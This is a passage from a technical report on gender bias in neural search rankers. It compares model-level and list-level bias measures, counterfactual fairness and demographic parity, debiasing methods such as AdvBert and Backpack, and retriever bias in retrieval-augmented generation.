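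After the swap, the bonus goes to the four documents whose wording changed from male to female. They score 1.08, 1.03, 0.98 and 0.88, while F1 and F2 fall to 0.75 and 0.65. The top four are now M1, M2, M3 and M4, and only M1 and M2 were in the original top four. The rank-biased overlap between the two lists (p = 0.9, extrapolated from four results) is 0.46, compared with 1 for the gender-blind ranker.

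NFaiRR gives both original lists the same score whether the threshold τ is 0 or 1. With τ at 0, both score 0, provided that the background set contains at least one neutral document. With τ at 1, both score 1, because each document has only one gendered term.

The second ranker balances the top four by replacing M3 with the less relevant F2, which lowers their average relevance from 0.825 to 0.788.

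Changing the size of the bonus shows how loosely the two kinds of bias are connected:

| Bonus for female wording | Top four | TExFAIR | Overlap after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.18 | M1, M2, M3, M4 | 0 | 0.46 |
| 0 | M1, M2, M3, F1 | 0.34 | 1 |
| 0.03 | M1, M2, M3, F1 | 0.34 | 1 |
| 0.18 | F1, M1, M2, F2 | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| 0.30 | F1, F2, M1, M2 | 0.73 | 0.39 |

The rankers with a penalty of 0.18 and a bonus of 0.18 have the same overlap because each orders the original collection the way the other orders the swapped collection. But by TExFAIR, one returns the worst possible list and the other returns the best in the table. Even the ranker with a bonus of 0.30, which puts both female documents first, scores more than twice as high as the gender-blind ranker.

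### Bias that offsets a skewed collection

The second ranker's bonus helps only because the male documents are more numerous and, on average, more relevant. The swapped collection can stand for a different query whose best documents are mostly about women. For that query, the same bonus produces an all-female list with a TExFAIR of 0.

Averaging TExFAIR over queries can still favour the biased ranker. With one query of each kind, the biased ranker would average 0.44 and the gender-blind ranker 0.34, although the bias helped with only one of the two queries.

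### Opposite biases on different queries

Biases can also cancel in an average without making any single list more balanced. Suppose that for both "CEO" and "nurse" the collection has four male and four female passages, with relevance scores of 0.80, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.65 in each group. A ranker adds 0.20 to the scores of male passages for "CEO" and female passages for "nurse". Its top four are all male for "CEO" and all female for "nurse".

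Boolean average rank bias is 1 for "CEO" and −1 for "nurse", and the score gaps are also equal in size and opposite in direction. Both measures cancel when averaged over the two queries, so the lists and the model look unbiased. Unsigned measures show the bias, since TExFAIR is 0 for each list and a gender swap replaces all four results for each query.

The same thing can happen in causal studies of discrimination. In *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025) discuss graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. One measure of bias there is the natural direct effect, which is how much an applicant's chance of admission would change if the sex on the form changed but the choice of department did not. They point out that this effect can be zero even if one department favours men and another favours women.

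### Differences too small to change the order

With a bonus of 0.03, the ranker in the worked example scores the female version of every document higher, so a test on matched documents would give a preference rate of 100%. But neighbouring documents differ in relevance by 0.05, so the bonus never changes their order, and the ranker returns the same lists as the gender-blind ranker.

Document scores are much closer together in real collections. If they were 0.005 apart, the same bonus could move a female document above as many as five male ones, so a gap that has no effect on the ranking for one query can change it for another.

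### A penalty on all gendered text

A ranker can make its lists more neutral by lowering the scores of male and female passages equally. Suppose two male passages have relevance 0.90 and 0.85, a female one has 0.80, and four neutral ones have 0.78, 0.74, 0.72 and 0.68. The gendered passages are equally long and contain the same number of gendered terms, at least two each.

A gender-blind ranker returns the two male passages, the female one and a neutral one, a list that scores 0.17 on NFaiRR and 0.56 on TExFAIR. A ranker that subtracts 0.20 from the score of every gendered passage returns three neutral passages followed by a male one, and both measures rise to 0.83. Swapping male and female terms changes neither ranker's order, so only a comparison with neutral versions of the passages reveals the penalty. The average relevance of the top four also falls, from 0.833 to 0.785.

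Some methods for reducing bias could teach a model such a penalty, because they aim for neutral results. *Predictive Uncertainty-based Bias Mitigation in Ranking* (Heuss, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) uses one such method as a baseline. The method adds a neutrality term to the training objective, with a coefficient that sets the term's weight.

AdvBert, developed by Rekabsaz and colleagues, works less directly. It trains a second network to predict from a BERT re-ranker's internal vector whether the text is gendered, and trains BERT to make that network fail while still predicting relevance. On the 215 sensitive queries, this raised the larger model's NFaiRR from 0.854 to 0.931 but lowered its mean reciprocal rank, the measure of accuracy, from 0.216 to 0.160. A milder version reached an NFaiRR of 0.900 with almost no loss of accuracy (0.215).

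If the training works as intended, AdvBert ignores whether text is gendered instead of penalising gendered text. Its NFaiRR is consistent with this, because it stays below the 0.948 that random order would give. But the training labels only separate gendered text from neutral text. Neither the labels nor NFaiRR can show whether AdvBert treats male and female text alike.

### Reordering after scoring

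A system can also balance a list without changing the model. The ranker that penalises female wording by 0.18, for example, returns four male documents. If the system then alternates between the best remaining male and female documents, starting with the higher-scoring one, the list becomes M1, F1, M2, F2, and TExFAIR rises from 0 to 0.83. The model still scores the female version of every document 0.18 lower than the male version, so another product that uses it without the reordering would show the all-male list again.

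Because of the reordering, a swap test that uses only the final lists also misses much of the bias. After the swap, the system returns F1, M1, F2 and M2, the same four documents in a different order. The overlap between the lists before and after the swap is 0.87, compared with 0.46 for the model's own rankings. Measuring intrinsic bias therefore requires the scores or rankings from before the reordering.

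Another baseline that Heuss and colleagues tested reorders the first 50 documents for each query to maximize nDCG while keeping NFaiRR at or above a chosen minimum. Because NFaiRR rewards neutral documents, the reordering can reach that minimum without evening out the exposure of men and women.

### Whether a preference for neutral text explains the fairer lists of neural rankers

The equal penalty may occur in real models. The five dense retrievers that Chen and colleagues tested tended to score gendered text below neutral text, and the five that Abolghasemi and colleagues tested had higher NFaiRR than BM25. TAS-B, a version of DistilBERT, appears to be in both studies, and its NFaiRR on the sensitive queries was 0.909, against 0.807 for BM25. Dense retrievers may therefore return more neutral lists partly because they score neutral text higher. Neither study tested this explanation, which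 is inferred from separate experiments on different texts.

The rival explanation is accuracy: relevant passages may simply be neutral more often. The test in which Rekabsaz and colleagues moved relevant passages to the top of each list makes it possible to estimate how neutral those passages are. Moving one passage from outside the top ten to first place changes NFaiRR by about

$$\Delta \approx \frac{\omega(\text{relevant passage})-\text{average }\omega\text{ of the list}}{4.54}$$

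where ω is a document's neutrality and 4.54 is the sum of the ten position weights. Multiplying BM25's gain of 0.023 on the 215 sensitive queries by 4.54 gives 0.104, and adding BM25's own score of 0.786 puts the neutrality of a relevant passage at about 0.89. The same calculation gives between 0.87 and 0.89 for all ten rankers in the study. It is rough, because some relevant passages were already in the top ten and the list's average is only approximate.

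On these queries, relevant passages are more neutral than BM25's results and slightly more neutral than those of the two BERT models, which scored 0.852 and 0.854. If BERT returned more passages like the relevant ones, its NFaiRR would rise about as much as it did, so relevance could explain all of BERT's advantage here. This pattern does not hold in general, because the same exercise lowered every ranker's score on the 30 benchmark queries.

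Two other rankers in the study by Abolghasemi and colleagues, UniCOIL and DeepImpact, support the same conclusion. They match words, as BM25 does, but a neural network sets each word's weight. A pronoun absent from the query can affect the score only indirectly, by changing the weights of other words. Yet on the sensitive queries these models had NFaiRR scores of 0.893 and 0.883, close to those of the three re-rankers, so better weights seem to be enough to produce more neutral lists.

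However, accuracy does not explain the differences among the neural models. On the non-gendered queries, MiniLM was the most accurate of the ten and had the lowest NFaiRR. All five dense retrievers had higher NFaiRR than all three re-rankers on both query sets, although the re-rankers were more accurate on the non-gendered queries. This could be because dense retrievers prefer neutral text, or because the re-rankers can choose only from BM25's top 1,000 passages. Relevance probably accounts for much of the gap between BM25 and neural rankers, and a preference for neutral text may add to it in dense retrievers.

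### Counterfactual fairness and demographic parity

Researchers who study fairness in machine learning have a general version of the contrast between a biased model and a skewed list. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction fair to a person if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. Let A be the protected attribute, such as gender, X the person's other observed attributes, and U the background causes that none of the observed attributes influence. A predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if

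$$P(\hat Y_{a}=y\mid x,a)=P(\hat Y_{a'}=y\mid x,a)$$

for every outcome y and every alternative value a′. Both sides describe a person who has attributes x and belongs to group a. The subscript gives the value of A in the actual or the imagined case. Everything that A causes changes with it, while U stays the same.

Demographic parity compares groups instead of two versions of one person. It requires that predictions have the same distribution in each group:

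$$P(\hat Y=y\mid A=0)=P(\hat Y=y\mid A=1)$$

In a search system, documents take the place of people, and the outcome can be whether a document reaches the top of the list. Gender-blindness is then a kind of counterfactual fairness, and parity means that male and female documents are equally likely to reach the top.

A more balanced list can be further from parity. In the worked example, the gender-blind ranker puts three of the four male documents (75%) and one of the two female documents (50%) in the top four. The ranker with the 0.18 bonus includes 50% of the male documents and 100% of the female ones. Its list is more balanced by TExFAIR, but its parity gap is twice as large and favors female documents. The two standards require the same gender mix only when the collection has equal numbers of male and female documents. Otherwise, a list can satisfy parity while being as uneven as the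 collection.

Counterfactual fairness can also be stricter than gender-blindness. Kusner and colleagues illustrate this with an insurer that predicts accidents from the colour of a car. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Drivers of a certain race also prefer red cars but have no more accidents than other drivers. An insurer that looked only at colour would overcharge drivers of that race without using race as an input. In a simple linear model, including race makes the prediction fair, because the model can then subtract the effect of race on colour.

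A ranker could have the same fault. Suppose it ignores "he" and "she" but favours any article that mentions a competition open only to men. Swapping the pronouns would not change its scores, but if the player had been a woman, the article would have named a different competition.

This possibility complicates the worked example, which assumes that the original relevance values are correct. The bonus is a bias only if they are. If the female documents scored 0.18 too low because of other content that differs between articles about men and women, the bonus would correct an error, but the gender swap would still flag the corrected ranker and pass the uncorrected one.

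The Berkeley admissions case also raises the question of what should stay fixed. As Bhadane and colleagues recount, the university admitted about 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the rates within departments did not differ significantly. Women had applied more often to departments that were hard to get into. Kusner and colleagues propose a path-dependent version of their definition for such cases. If we accept gender's influence on the choice of department as fair, only its remaining effect on admission counts as unfair. Swapping the gendered words in a text similarly treats the rest of the content as a legitimate basis for ranking.

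### The claim that the two standards are equivalent

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the two standards are basically equivalent across a whole population.

The first argument goes from counterfactual fairness to parity and rests on the assumption that the background causes U are independent of the protected attribute A. A counterfactually fair predictor gives the same distribution of results whatever value A takes, so results could differ between groups only if U did. Because U is independent of A, its distribution is the same in every group, and parity follows.

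The second part goes from parity to counterfactual fairness. We can treat the output of any predictor that satisfies parity as the background cause U and define a new predictor that returns U. Since the output has the same distribution in both groups, U is independent of A. Changing A doesn't change U, so the new predictor is counterfactually fair in this constructed model.

Silva, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, rejects the second part in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024), objecting that it treats a mathematical construction as if it were a real cause. Relabelling a predictor's output as U does not show what would have happened to a person if their gender had been different.

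Silva's counterexample uses a predictor that standardises each person's score within their own group:

$$\hat Y=\frac{X-\mu_A}{\sigma_A}$$

Here μ and σ are the group's mean and standard deviation. If each group's scores are normally distributed, this predictor satisfies parity. Let ρ be the correlation between a person's score and the score they would have had in the other group. Suppose ρ is 0.5 and someone scores two standard deviations above their group's mean. In the other group, their expected score would be only one standard deviation above that group's mean. The prediction would usually change, so the predictor is not counterfactually fair. One of the simple methods Rosenblatt and Witter recommend uses the same standardisation.

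Researchers cannot determine ρ from data on people, because nobody appears in both groups. With a ranker, they can write both versions of a document and score each one to check whether the change of wording alters the result. They still cannot observe how the document would have read if its subject had been of another gender.

A ranker can achieve parity without being gender-blind, as a variation on the worked example shows. If the ranker adds a bonus of 0.07 for female wording, its top three documents are M1, M2 and F1, which are half of the male documents and half of the female ones. Yet changing the gender in any document still changes its score. The gender-blind ranker selects M1, M2 and M3, which are 75% of the male documents and none of the female ones.

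### When one standard implies the other

Silva accepts that counterfactual fairness implies parity when the predictor uses only background causes independent of the protected attribute. In a search system, this would mean that everything relevant about a document was unrelated to its gender. A skewed collection breaks this condition, and so does the worked example, where male documents are more relevant on average.

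Even if gender and relevance were unrelated to begin with, the condition can fail because of how people enter the dataset. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, give the example of law school applications. If society discourages women from studying law, some men who applied would not have done so had they been born female, so the women who did apply do not reliably show what those men would have been like as women. Fawkes and colleagues prove that when sex is as good as random in the population, all counterfactually fair predictors satisfy parity only if selection preserves that randomness.

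The way documents are selected can also skew a list. Suppose people write equally good articles about male and female footballers, but a website publishes half of those about men and only the best tenth of those about women. The published articles about women will be better on average, so a gender-blind ranker will place them higher and fail parity.

*Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) works out which group standard matches counterfactual fairness under different causes of bias. Its results assume that the protected attribute and the true outcome do not affect each other, so any association between them in the data comes from how the data were generated. If the labels are biased but the true outcomes are not, a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies parity. If both the outcome and the protected attribute affect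 who enters the data, the matching standard is equalised odds, which requires that people with the same outcome have the same chance of a positive prediction, whatever their group.

They checked this on income data with a simulated protected attribute. When the labels were biased, the predictor's parity gap was −0.0005. When selection depended on the outcome, its parity gap was about 0.13, but its equalised-odds gap was only −0.002. For search, this suggests that when the skew comes from what people publish, it is better to compare how often relevant male and relevant female documents reach the top than to compare all male with all female documents.

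Inferring counterfactual fairness from a group result requires another assumption, faithfulness, which rules out cases where separate causal effects exactly cancel. Fawkes and colleagues note that researchers usually justify it by arguing that exact cancellation is unlikely to arise by chance, but they add that some effects exist precisely to balance others, as in policy decisions. A ranker tuned to return balanced lists is such a case, because the tuning rewards any response to gender that offsets the collection's imbalance. Developers also rarely need an exact balance. The ranker with the 0.18 bonus reaches a TExFAIR of 0.88 without exact cancellation.

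### What each combination means in practice

A model, biased or unbiased, can therefore return either a balanced or a skewed list. The table sorts models and lists into two categories each, but real rankers differ by degree, and whether a list counts as balanced depends on the measure. BM25 is close to the gender-blind row for non-gendered queries, and its lists for the sensitive queries belong in the skewed column. Neural rankers are harder to place because no one has shown how much of the balance in their lists comes from their response to gender.

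| | Balanced list | Skewed list |
|---|---|---|
| **Gender-blind model** | The searcher sees a balanced set of results, and gender has not displaced a better answer. The developer has nothing to correct in the model, but the balance depends on the collection and can disappear when the documents change. | The searcher sees mostly one gender, because those documents matched the query best or were more common. Removing gender from the model will not help. The developer can add documents or reorder the results, after deciding whether the skew is a fault for that query. |
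| **Gender-sensitive model** | The searcher sees a balanced set of results but may miss a more relevant document. The developer could overlook the bias, which may reappear with other queries, another collection or a product that lacks the reordering step. | The searcher sees mostly one gender, and the wording of the documents may be part of the reason. The developer needs to test matched documents to learn which way the model leans. If it leans against the skew, removing its bias will make the list worse. |

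## Whether one kind of bias predicts or changes the other

A ranking model and the lists it returns can each be biased without the other, but the two kinds of bias might go together in most real systems. If they do, a developer could estimate one from the other or reduce both at once. Researchers have looked for this link by correlating measurements from different levels of a system and by altering models to see what changes.

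### Correlations within search systems

*Measuring Gender Bias in Information Retrieval Models* (Ratz, 2023) measures gender bias in the vectors that models compute for queries (intrinsic bias), in how models rank a selected set of documents (semi-extrinsic bias), and in full search results (extrinsic bias). This report calls the first representation bias and the last output bias. Semi-extrinsic bias is closer to intrinsic bias, because the researcher controls which documents are ranked.

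Bias in the search results had a moderate positive correlation with bias in the query vectors across three models, and a high positive correlation with bias in the rankings of selected documents across five models. But two of those five, taken alone, showed no correlation or a negative one.

Individual models have their own correlations, so the data points are presumably queries. If so, queries with biased search results tend to show bias at the other levels too. This could happen without one bias causing the other, because the same kind of writing can skew both the collection and the associations a model learns in training.

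Testing whether a more biased model returns more biased lists requires comparing models. Abolghasemi and colleagues compared four rankers in a gender-swap experiment, and the ranker with the least fair lists changed least after the swap.

Ratz also developed ComSRB (comparative search result bias), which measures bias in search results without a word list. The method, published in *Measuring Bias in Search Results Through Retrieval List Comparison* (Ratz, Schedl and colleagues, 2024), compares the results of a neutral query with those of a male and a female variant of the same query. If seven of the top ten results for "best football players" also appear for "best male football players", but only one appears for "best female football players", the neutral query's results lean male, even if none of the passages contains a pronoun.

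On MS MARCO passages, Ratz and colleagues found that measures based on gendered words were highly sensitive to how a text is phrased, and that ComSRB was less so. They also found that irrelevant search results distort ComSRB more easily.

ComSRB also relies on the ranker being tested to produce the comparison lists. If a ranker gave little weight to the word "female", the two gendered variants of a query would return nearly the same results. The neutral list could not lean towards either, so the ranker would look balanced because it handled gendered queries badly. If the collection had more text about men's football, the neutral results could lean male even under a gender-blind ranker. ComSRB therefore measures bias in the output, not the model's own contribution to it.

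### The dispute over word vectors and language models

Researchers on language processing have argued for longer about whether bias inside a model predicts bias in its use. What they call intrinsic bias is representation bias in the terms used here. The most common measure is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). For a word w, a set of male words A and a set of female words B, it computes

$$s(w)=\operatorname*{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname*{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

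where the cosine is higher when two vectors point in more similar directions. WEAT then compares the average of s for two groups of words, such as careers and family, and divides the difference by the standard deviation of s.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues made many versions of the same word vectors with different amounts of bias. For some, they removed sentences from the training text. Removing stereotypical sentences, such as "She was a talented housekeeper", lowers the bias, and removing sentences that go against the stereotype raises it. For others, they moved chosen words closer together or further apart in the finished vectors. They then built applications on each version and measured how unequally these performed for men and women.

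The clearest link was in a test of whom a pronoun refers to, where WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with the performance gap for word2vec word vectors but none for fastText vectors. In English hate-speech detection, WEAT's correlation with the gap in recall (the share of hateful tweets the system catches) was positive when the researchers had changed the bias by altering the finished vectors and negative when they had altered the training text.

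Katô and Miyao corrected a large mismatch between the words in WEAT and those in the pronoun test, WinoBias. One of the WEAT word lists, for example, concerns mathematics and the arts, while WinoBias concerns occupations. With the old lists, the correlations ranged from −0.22 to 0.11. When Katô and Miyao took the WEAT words from WinoBias, the correlations rose to between 0.83 and 0.91. For gender bias in hate-speech detection, matching the words helped little, and the correlations stayed between −0.14 and 0.33.

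Katô and Miyao also used the new words to decide which vectors to alter, so the high correlations show that pushing occupation words towards or away from male words changes both measures together. They are weaker evidence that WEAT would predict differences between models that nobody had altered in this way. Even vectors with a WEAT score of zero left a performance gap of about 0.1 on WinoBias.

The choice of test data can also create or remove a correlation. Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *Choose Your Lenses*, studied models that predict a person's occupation from a biography. They measured internal bias by how easily a second model could extract gender from the first model's vectors. This measure accounted for 57% of the variation in one measure of unfair predictions when they computed it on the biographies, but 2.5% when they computed it on the WinoBias sentences.

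Test data also affected the bias measured in the application. For each occupation, Orgad and Belinkov compared the share of women in the training data with the gap in precision (the share of the model's predictions that were right) between women and men. For the same model, the correlation was 0.71 on the original test set and −0.89 after they removed test examples so that each occupation had equal numbers of women and men.

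In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) found similar instability among the internal measures. Many gave incompatible results, depending on the sentence templates, word lists and method of extracting vectors. The researchers recommend testing applications directly.

### What carries over to ranking

WinoBias, one of the application tests in this dispute, is closer to a test of a ranker's intrinsic bias than to a test of output bias. It uses pairs of sentences that differ in the gender of a pronoun, which resembles scoring matched documents. The correlations of 0.83 to 0.91 therefore suggest that representation bias can predict a ranker's intrinsic bias, provided that both measurements use the same words. A researcher could check this by comparing the gender associations of "nurse" in a ranker's vectors with the score gap between male and female documents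 for the query "nurse".

The hate-speech test compares different tweets about men and women, so the result depends on the tweets' content as well as on the model. The test has more in common with a ranked list, and its correlations were weak. Katô and Miyao suggest a different reason for the weak correlations, that a hateful word does not always make a tweet hate speech.

Abolghasemi and colleagues used the same queries, collection and gendered terms for CRBO and the list scores, so mismatched data can't easily explain why the two disagreed. In ranking, the same gender preference can also balance the list for one query and skew it for another. The correlation between a ranker's preference and the balance of its lists could therefore be positive, negative or zero, depending on the mix of queries.

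A preference for neutral text should have a more consistent effect. In a toy retrieval task from *On Debiasing Text Embeddings Through Context Injection* (2024), a neutral query with a fixed number of results would miss both male and female passages.

### Removing gender from the ranker

Changing a model's response to gender can show whether that response causes the skew in its lists, which a correlation can't. The simplest way to change it is to delete gendered words before the ranker scores the text. Rekabsaz and colleagues tried this on both queries and passages in a pilot study and saw no improvement in the fairness of the lists.

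A ranker that never receives "he" or "she" cannot respond to them, so if its response to these words had been the main cause of the skew, removing them in this small experiment should have made the lists fairer. But Rekabsaz and colleagues give no figures, so a small effect may have gone unnoticed, and other clues to gender would have stayed in the text.

Their main method, AdvBert, instead trains the ranker against a second network that learns to detect gendered text. Each correction that would help the second network also goes back to the ranker, multiplied by −λ, so the ranker changes in a way that makes detection harder. The constant λ sets the strength of this reversed correction, and they tried values from 0.1 to 0.8. They also had to balance the training data, because about 79% of the examples were non-gendered and the second network had not learned to detect gender well.

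Unlike the pilot, AdvBert made the lists considerably fairer. On the 215 sensitive queries, the NFaiRR score of the smaller of the two models rose from 0.852 to 0.915. One possible reason is that the model lost accuracy, since a ranker that gets worse at judging relevance moves closer to random order, which scores 0.948. That can't be the whole explanation, because a milder version of the larger model also became fairer with almost no loss of accuracy.

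Rekabsaz and colleagues saved 160 versions of the smaller model and 80 of the larger one, and used cross-validation to pick those with the best NFaiRR. This favours versions that return neutral lists, which may not be the ones whose vectors contain the least gender information. They do not report how much gender information remained.

A third approach separates gender from relevance. In *Gender Disentangled Representation Learning in Neural Rankers*, Seyedsalehi, Salamat and colleagues split the ranker's vector for a query and document into two parts. One network learns to predict gender from the first part, and another learns to judge relevance from the second, which is the only part that affects the ranking.

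They report that this made the lists less biased without reducing accuracy, and made accuracy more even between male and female queries. But training one part to contain gender doesn't by itself remove it from the other. Seyedsalehi (2025), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Neural Retrieval Systems*, also tested a version with an adversarial network, the technique AdvBert uses.

If the part of the vector a ranker used contained no gender information, the ranker could not distinguish queries that differ only in gender, such as "NCAA women's scores" and "NCAA men's scores". The reported accuracy on gendered queries suggests either that most of them can be answered from their other words or that some gender information remains.

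### Training the ranker to avoid gendered text

Other methods change what the ranker learns to treat as relevant. A neural ranker is usually trained on a query with one relevant passage and one or more irrelevant ones, called negative examples. In 2022, Bigdeli and colleagues chose the negative examples partly by how much gendered wording they contained, so that more of them had a strong gender skew. The method needs no change to the model itself.

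A ranker trained this way may learn to treat gendered wording as a sign of irrelevance. Its NFaiRR of 0.968 on the sensitive queries is higher than the 0.948 that Rekabsaz and colleagues calculated for random order. If both studies calculated the measure in the same way, the ranker probably penalises gendered text rather than merely ignoring gender, because relevant passages on these queries seem to be less neutral than the average candidate.

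Seyedsalehi built such a penalty into the training objective and compared six versions. Three penalised biased documents and three rewarded unbiased ones. Within each group, one version applied to relevant documents, one to irrelevant documents and one to both. With a small BERT model, penalising only relevant documents cut average rank bias on the 215 sensitive queries by 59.5%, compared with 46.3% for penalising both kinds. But penalising both kinds improved NFaiRR more, by 12.0% compared with 8.2%.

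These results depend heavily on how the model is trained. The figures above come from pairwise training, in which the model learns to score a relevant document above an irrelevant one. When the model instead learned to score each document separately, the same penalty on relevant documents cut average rank bias by only 13.9%.

Judging a method by how far a signed measure falls can also mislead. With Electra-small, another small model, rewarding both kinds of document reduced average rank bias by 135.6% on the sensitive queries. A fall of more than 100% means the lists now lean the other way, about a third as strongly as before.

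### Turning gender down while the ranker runs

Afzali, Velae and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Gender Bias in Retrieval via a Backpack Architecture*, reduced bias without retraining the ranker. They used a Backpack model, which gives each word several fixed vectors, called senses, that capture different aspects of its meaning. The model represents a text as a weighted sum of these vectors:

$$o_i=\sum_{j}\sum_{\ell} M(\ell)\,\alpha_{\ell ij}\,C(x_j)_\ell$$

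Here C(x_j)_ℓ is the vector for sense ℓ of the word x_j, and α is a weight that depends on the context. M(ℓ) is the factor that Afzali and colleagues added. To choose which senses to reduce, they compared the vectors for pairs such as "he" and "she" in each sense and found the two senses where the paired vectors differed most. They multiplied those two by λ and left the rest unchanged.

With λ at 0.5, average rank bias over the first ten results fell by about an eighth, from 0.064 to 0.056, on the 1,765 non-gendered queries. BM25 scored 0.063 on the same measure. Afzali and colleagues report no significance test. The direction of the bias is also uncertain. Their formula subtracts male from female wording, so a positive value should mean a lean towards women, but Rekabsaz and Schedl found that BM25 leaned towards men on these queries.

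The table compares the methods for which before-and-after figures or percentage changes are available. Accuracy is mean reciprocal rank.

| Method | Queries | Change in lists | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBert, smaller model | 215 | NFaiRR from 0.852 to 0.915 | From 0.188 to 0.149 |
| AdvBert, larger model | 215 | NFaiRR from 0.854 to 0.931 | From 0.216 to 0.160 |
| Penalty on relevant documents | 215 | NFaiRR up 8.2%; average rank bias down 59.5% | Up 10.7% |
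| Penalty on relevant documents | 1,765 | NFaiRR up 8.8%; average rank bias down 64.5% | Up 1.1% |
| Backpack, λ = 0.5 | 1,765 | Average rank bias from 0.064 to 0.056 | From 0.334 to 0.325 on general queries |

The 10.7% rise in accuracy is probably partly due to the small query set, since accuracy rose only 1.1% when the same method was used on the larger one.

### Which levels the tests covered

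The evaluations of AdvBert, the training penalty and the Backpack ranker used list measures and accuracy but no swap test, so it is unknown whether these methods made the rankers less sensitive to gender or taught them to avoid gendered text. Seyedsalehi's evaluation of the separated vectors also tested the gender associations that remain in the part used for ranking. These tests measure representation bias but do not show how the score changes when a document's gender is swapped.

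To test whether one kind of bias predicts or changes the other, researchers would need to score male, female and neutral versions of the same documents, because swapping male and female terms would not reveal a penalty that applies equally to all gendered text. The Backpack ranker would suit this test because researchers could lower λ in steps and record both the score gaps between versions and the bias scores of the ranked lists at each step.

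Studies of other interventions have the opposite limitation, because they did not measure the balance of ranked lists. Chen and colleagues steered attention heads and measured score gaps. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on balanced pairs and tested its choices on other pairs.

Ratz instead fine-tuned search models on biased user data to make them more biased. Ten of 13 measurements across the models and levels rose. If the measurements were independent and equally likely to rise or fall, ten or more would rise about 5% of the time. But measurements of the same model are unlikely to be independent, so this is weak evidence of a general increase.

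Only the rankings of selected documents showed a statistically significant change. A fixed set of documents may reveal a small change in the model more clearly than full search results, where the make-up of the collection adds variation. If so, a developer who checked only full search results could miss that the model was becoming more biased.

### Biasing a retriever on purpose

In retrieval-augmented generation, a retriever finds passages and a language model uses them to write an answer. A bias in the retriever can therefore offset one in the language model in the answer the person asking sees. Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, tested this with questions that either a man's or a woman's name could answer correctly, such as "Who is a famous athlete known for breaking multiple records?"

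The bias score is the share of answers naming women minus the share naming men, so −1 means only men and 1 means only women. Without retrieval, six language models scored between −0.51 and −0.67. The retriever, a small dense model, scored −0.25 on the same measure, applied to the first passage it returned. With the retriever, the language models' answers scored between −0.51 and −0.66, hardly less biased than without it.

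Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the retriever to favour passages about women, to different degrees, and connected 20 of the resulting versions to each language model. They describe the result with a linear equation:

$$R=s\,E+L+\varepsilon$$

R is the bias of the final answers, E is the bias of the retrieved passages, and L is the bias of the language model on its own. The sensitivity s is how strongly the answers follow the passages, and ε covers other influences, such as irrelevant passages.

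The retriever had to be biased for the answers to be balanced, with a score of 0.38 for the smallest Llama model (8 billion parameters) and 0.32 for the largest (405 billion). For the largest model, a straight line through the starting point and the balance point has a slope of about 1.1, so its answers changed roughly as much as the retrieved passages did. On the same line, a retriever with a score of zero would leave the answers at about −0.36, which means that 68% would still name men if every answer named one man or one woman.

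This correction had little effect on accuracy. On a standard set of retrieval tasks, the original retriever had an nDCG of 0.526 for the first result, and the versions that balanced the answers scored between 0.519 and 0.528. The questions also had no single right answer, so the retriever could choose a passage about a woman without rejecting a better one about a man, which is not always possible in an ordinary search.

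Kim and colleagues conclude that making each component fairer is not always the best way to make the whole system fair. However, their "embedder bias" measures output bias, because they calculate it from the retrieved passages and it includes any skew in the collection. They did not score matched passages to isolate the retriever's own preference.

They did vary the collection separately. They found a retriever that balanced the answers of the largest Llama model when the collection was 352 documents, half about men and half about women. The answers stayed balanced after small changes in the mix, but larger changes made them biased again.

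Changing the language model can also unbalance the answers. In a parallel experiment on political bias, the retriever needed a bias score of 0.04 to balance the answers of the largest Llama model and 0.53 to balance those of Mistral, on a scale where positive values are conservative. Some other models responded so little to the retrieved passages that no retriever could balance their answers. A developer would have to tune the retriever again for a new language model. Anyone who used the tuned retriever for ordinary search would get results that leaned towards women.

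## What makes the model's own component hard to measure

To isolate a ranker's own response to gender, a researcher needs texts that differ only in gender, and these are hard to produce. Swapping "he" and "she" leaves many other words with gender associations unchanged, and it can make a passage false or odd. Even a swap that avoids both problems can alter a model's output for reasons unrelated to gender.

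### Stereotyped words that a swap leaves alone

Abolghasemi and colleagues argue that their own measure, CRBO, might not reflect a ranker's actual bias because it swaps only the words on a gender list. A model may also have learned to associate "nurse" or "babysitter" with women. The researchers describe such associations as a spectrum, with the listed words at its two ends.

How much this matters depends on what the test is meant to measure. "The nurse finished her shift" and "the nurse finished his shift" both contain "nurse", so anything that word adds to both scores cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The difference is a useful measure of how the pronoun affects the ranker's score for a passage about a nurse.

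But the gap leaves out any preference that works through stereotyped words. Suppose a ranker, given the query "what makes a good manager", places a passage praising "decisive" managers above one praising "supportive" managers because it associates both management and decisiveness with men. Neither word is on a gender list, so a full swap leaves both scores unchanged. Such words do affect language models. In the salary experiment by Keita and colleagues, male-associated descriptions raised the estimate more consistently than male names, titles and pronouns did.

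The natural remedy is to vary the gendered words and the stereotyped words separately. *Analysis and sample-size determination for $2^K$ audit experiments with binary response* (2025) covers designs of this kind, in which K features with two settings each produce 2^K versions of an application. A passage with two possible pronouns and two possible descriptions has four versions, and adding a choice between a male and a female first name makes eight. Comparing them would show whether a ranker's response to "she" depends on the description beside it. The studies of CRBO and of matched documents did not do this.

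The extra versions are easy to score but hard to interpret. "Decisive" and "supportive" differ in meaning, so a searcher may have good reason to prefer one passage. Before treating a gap in scores as bias, researchers would need people to confirm that the two versions answer the query equally well.

Another option is to grade words instead of sorting them into lists. Mousavian and colleagues describe the Sentence Bias Score, which uses word vectors to estimate how far a sentence's neutral words lean towards one gender. It gives more weight to the words that matter most to the sentence's meaning. A researcher could check whether passages that lean further towards one gender rank differently, but those passages would also differ in content.

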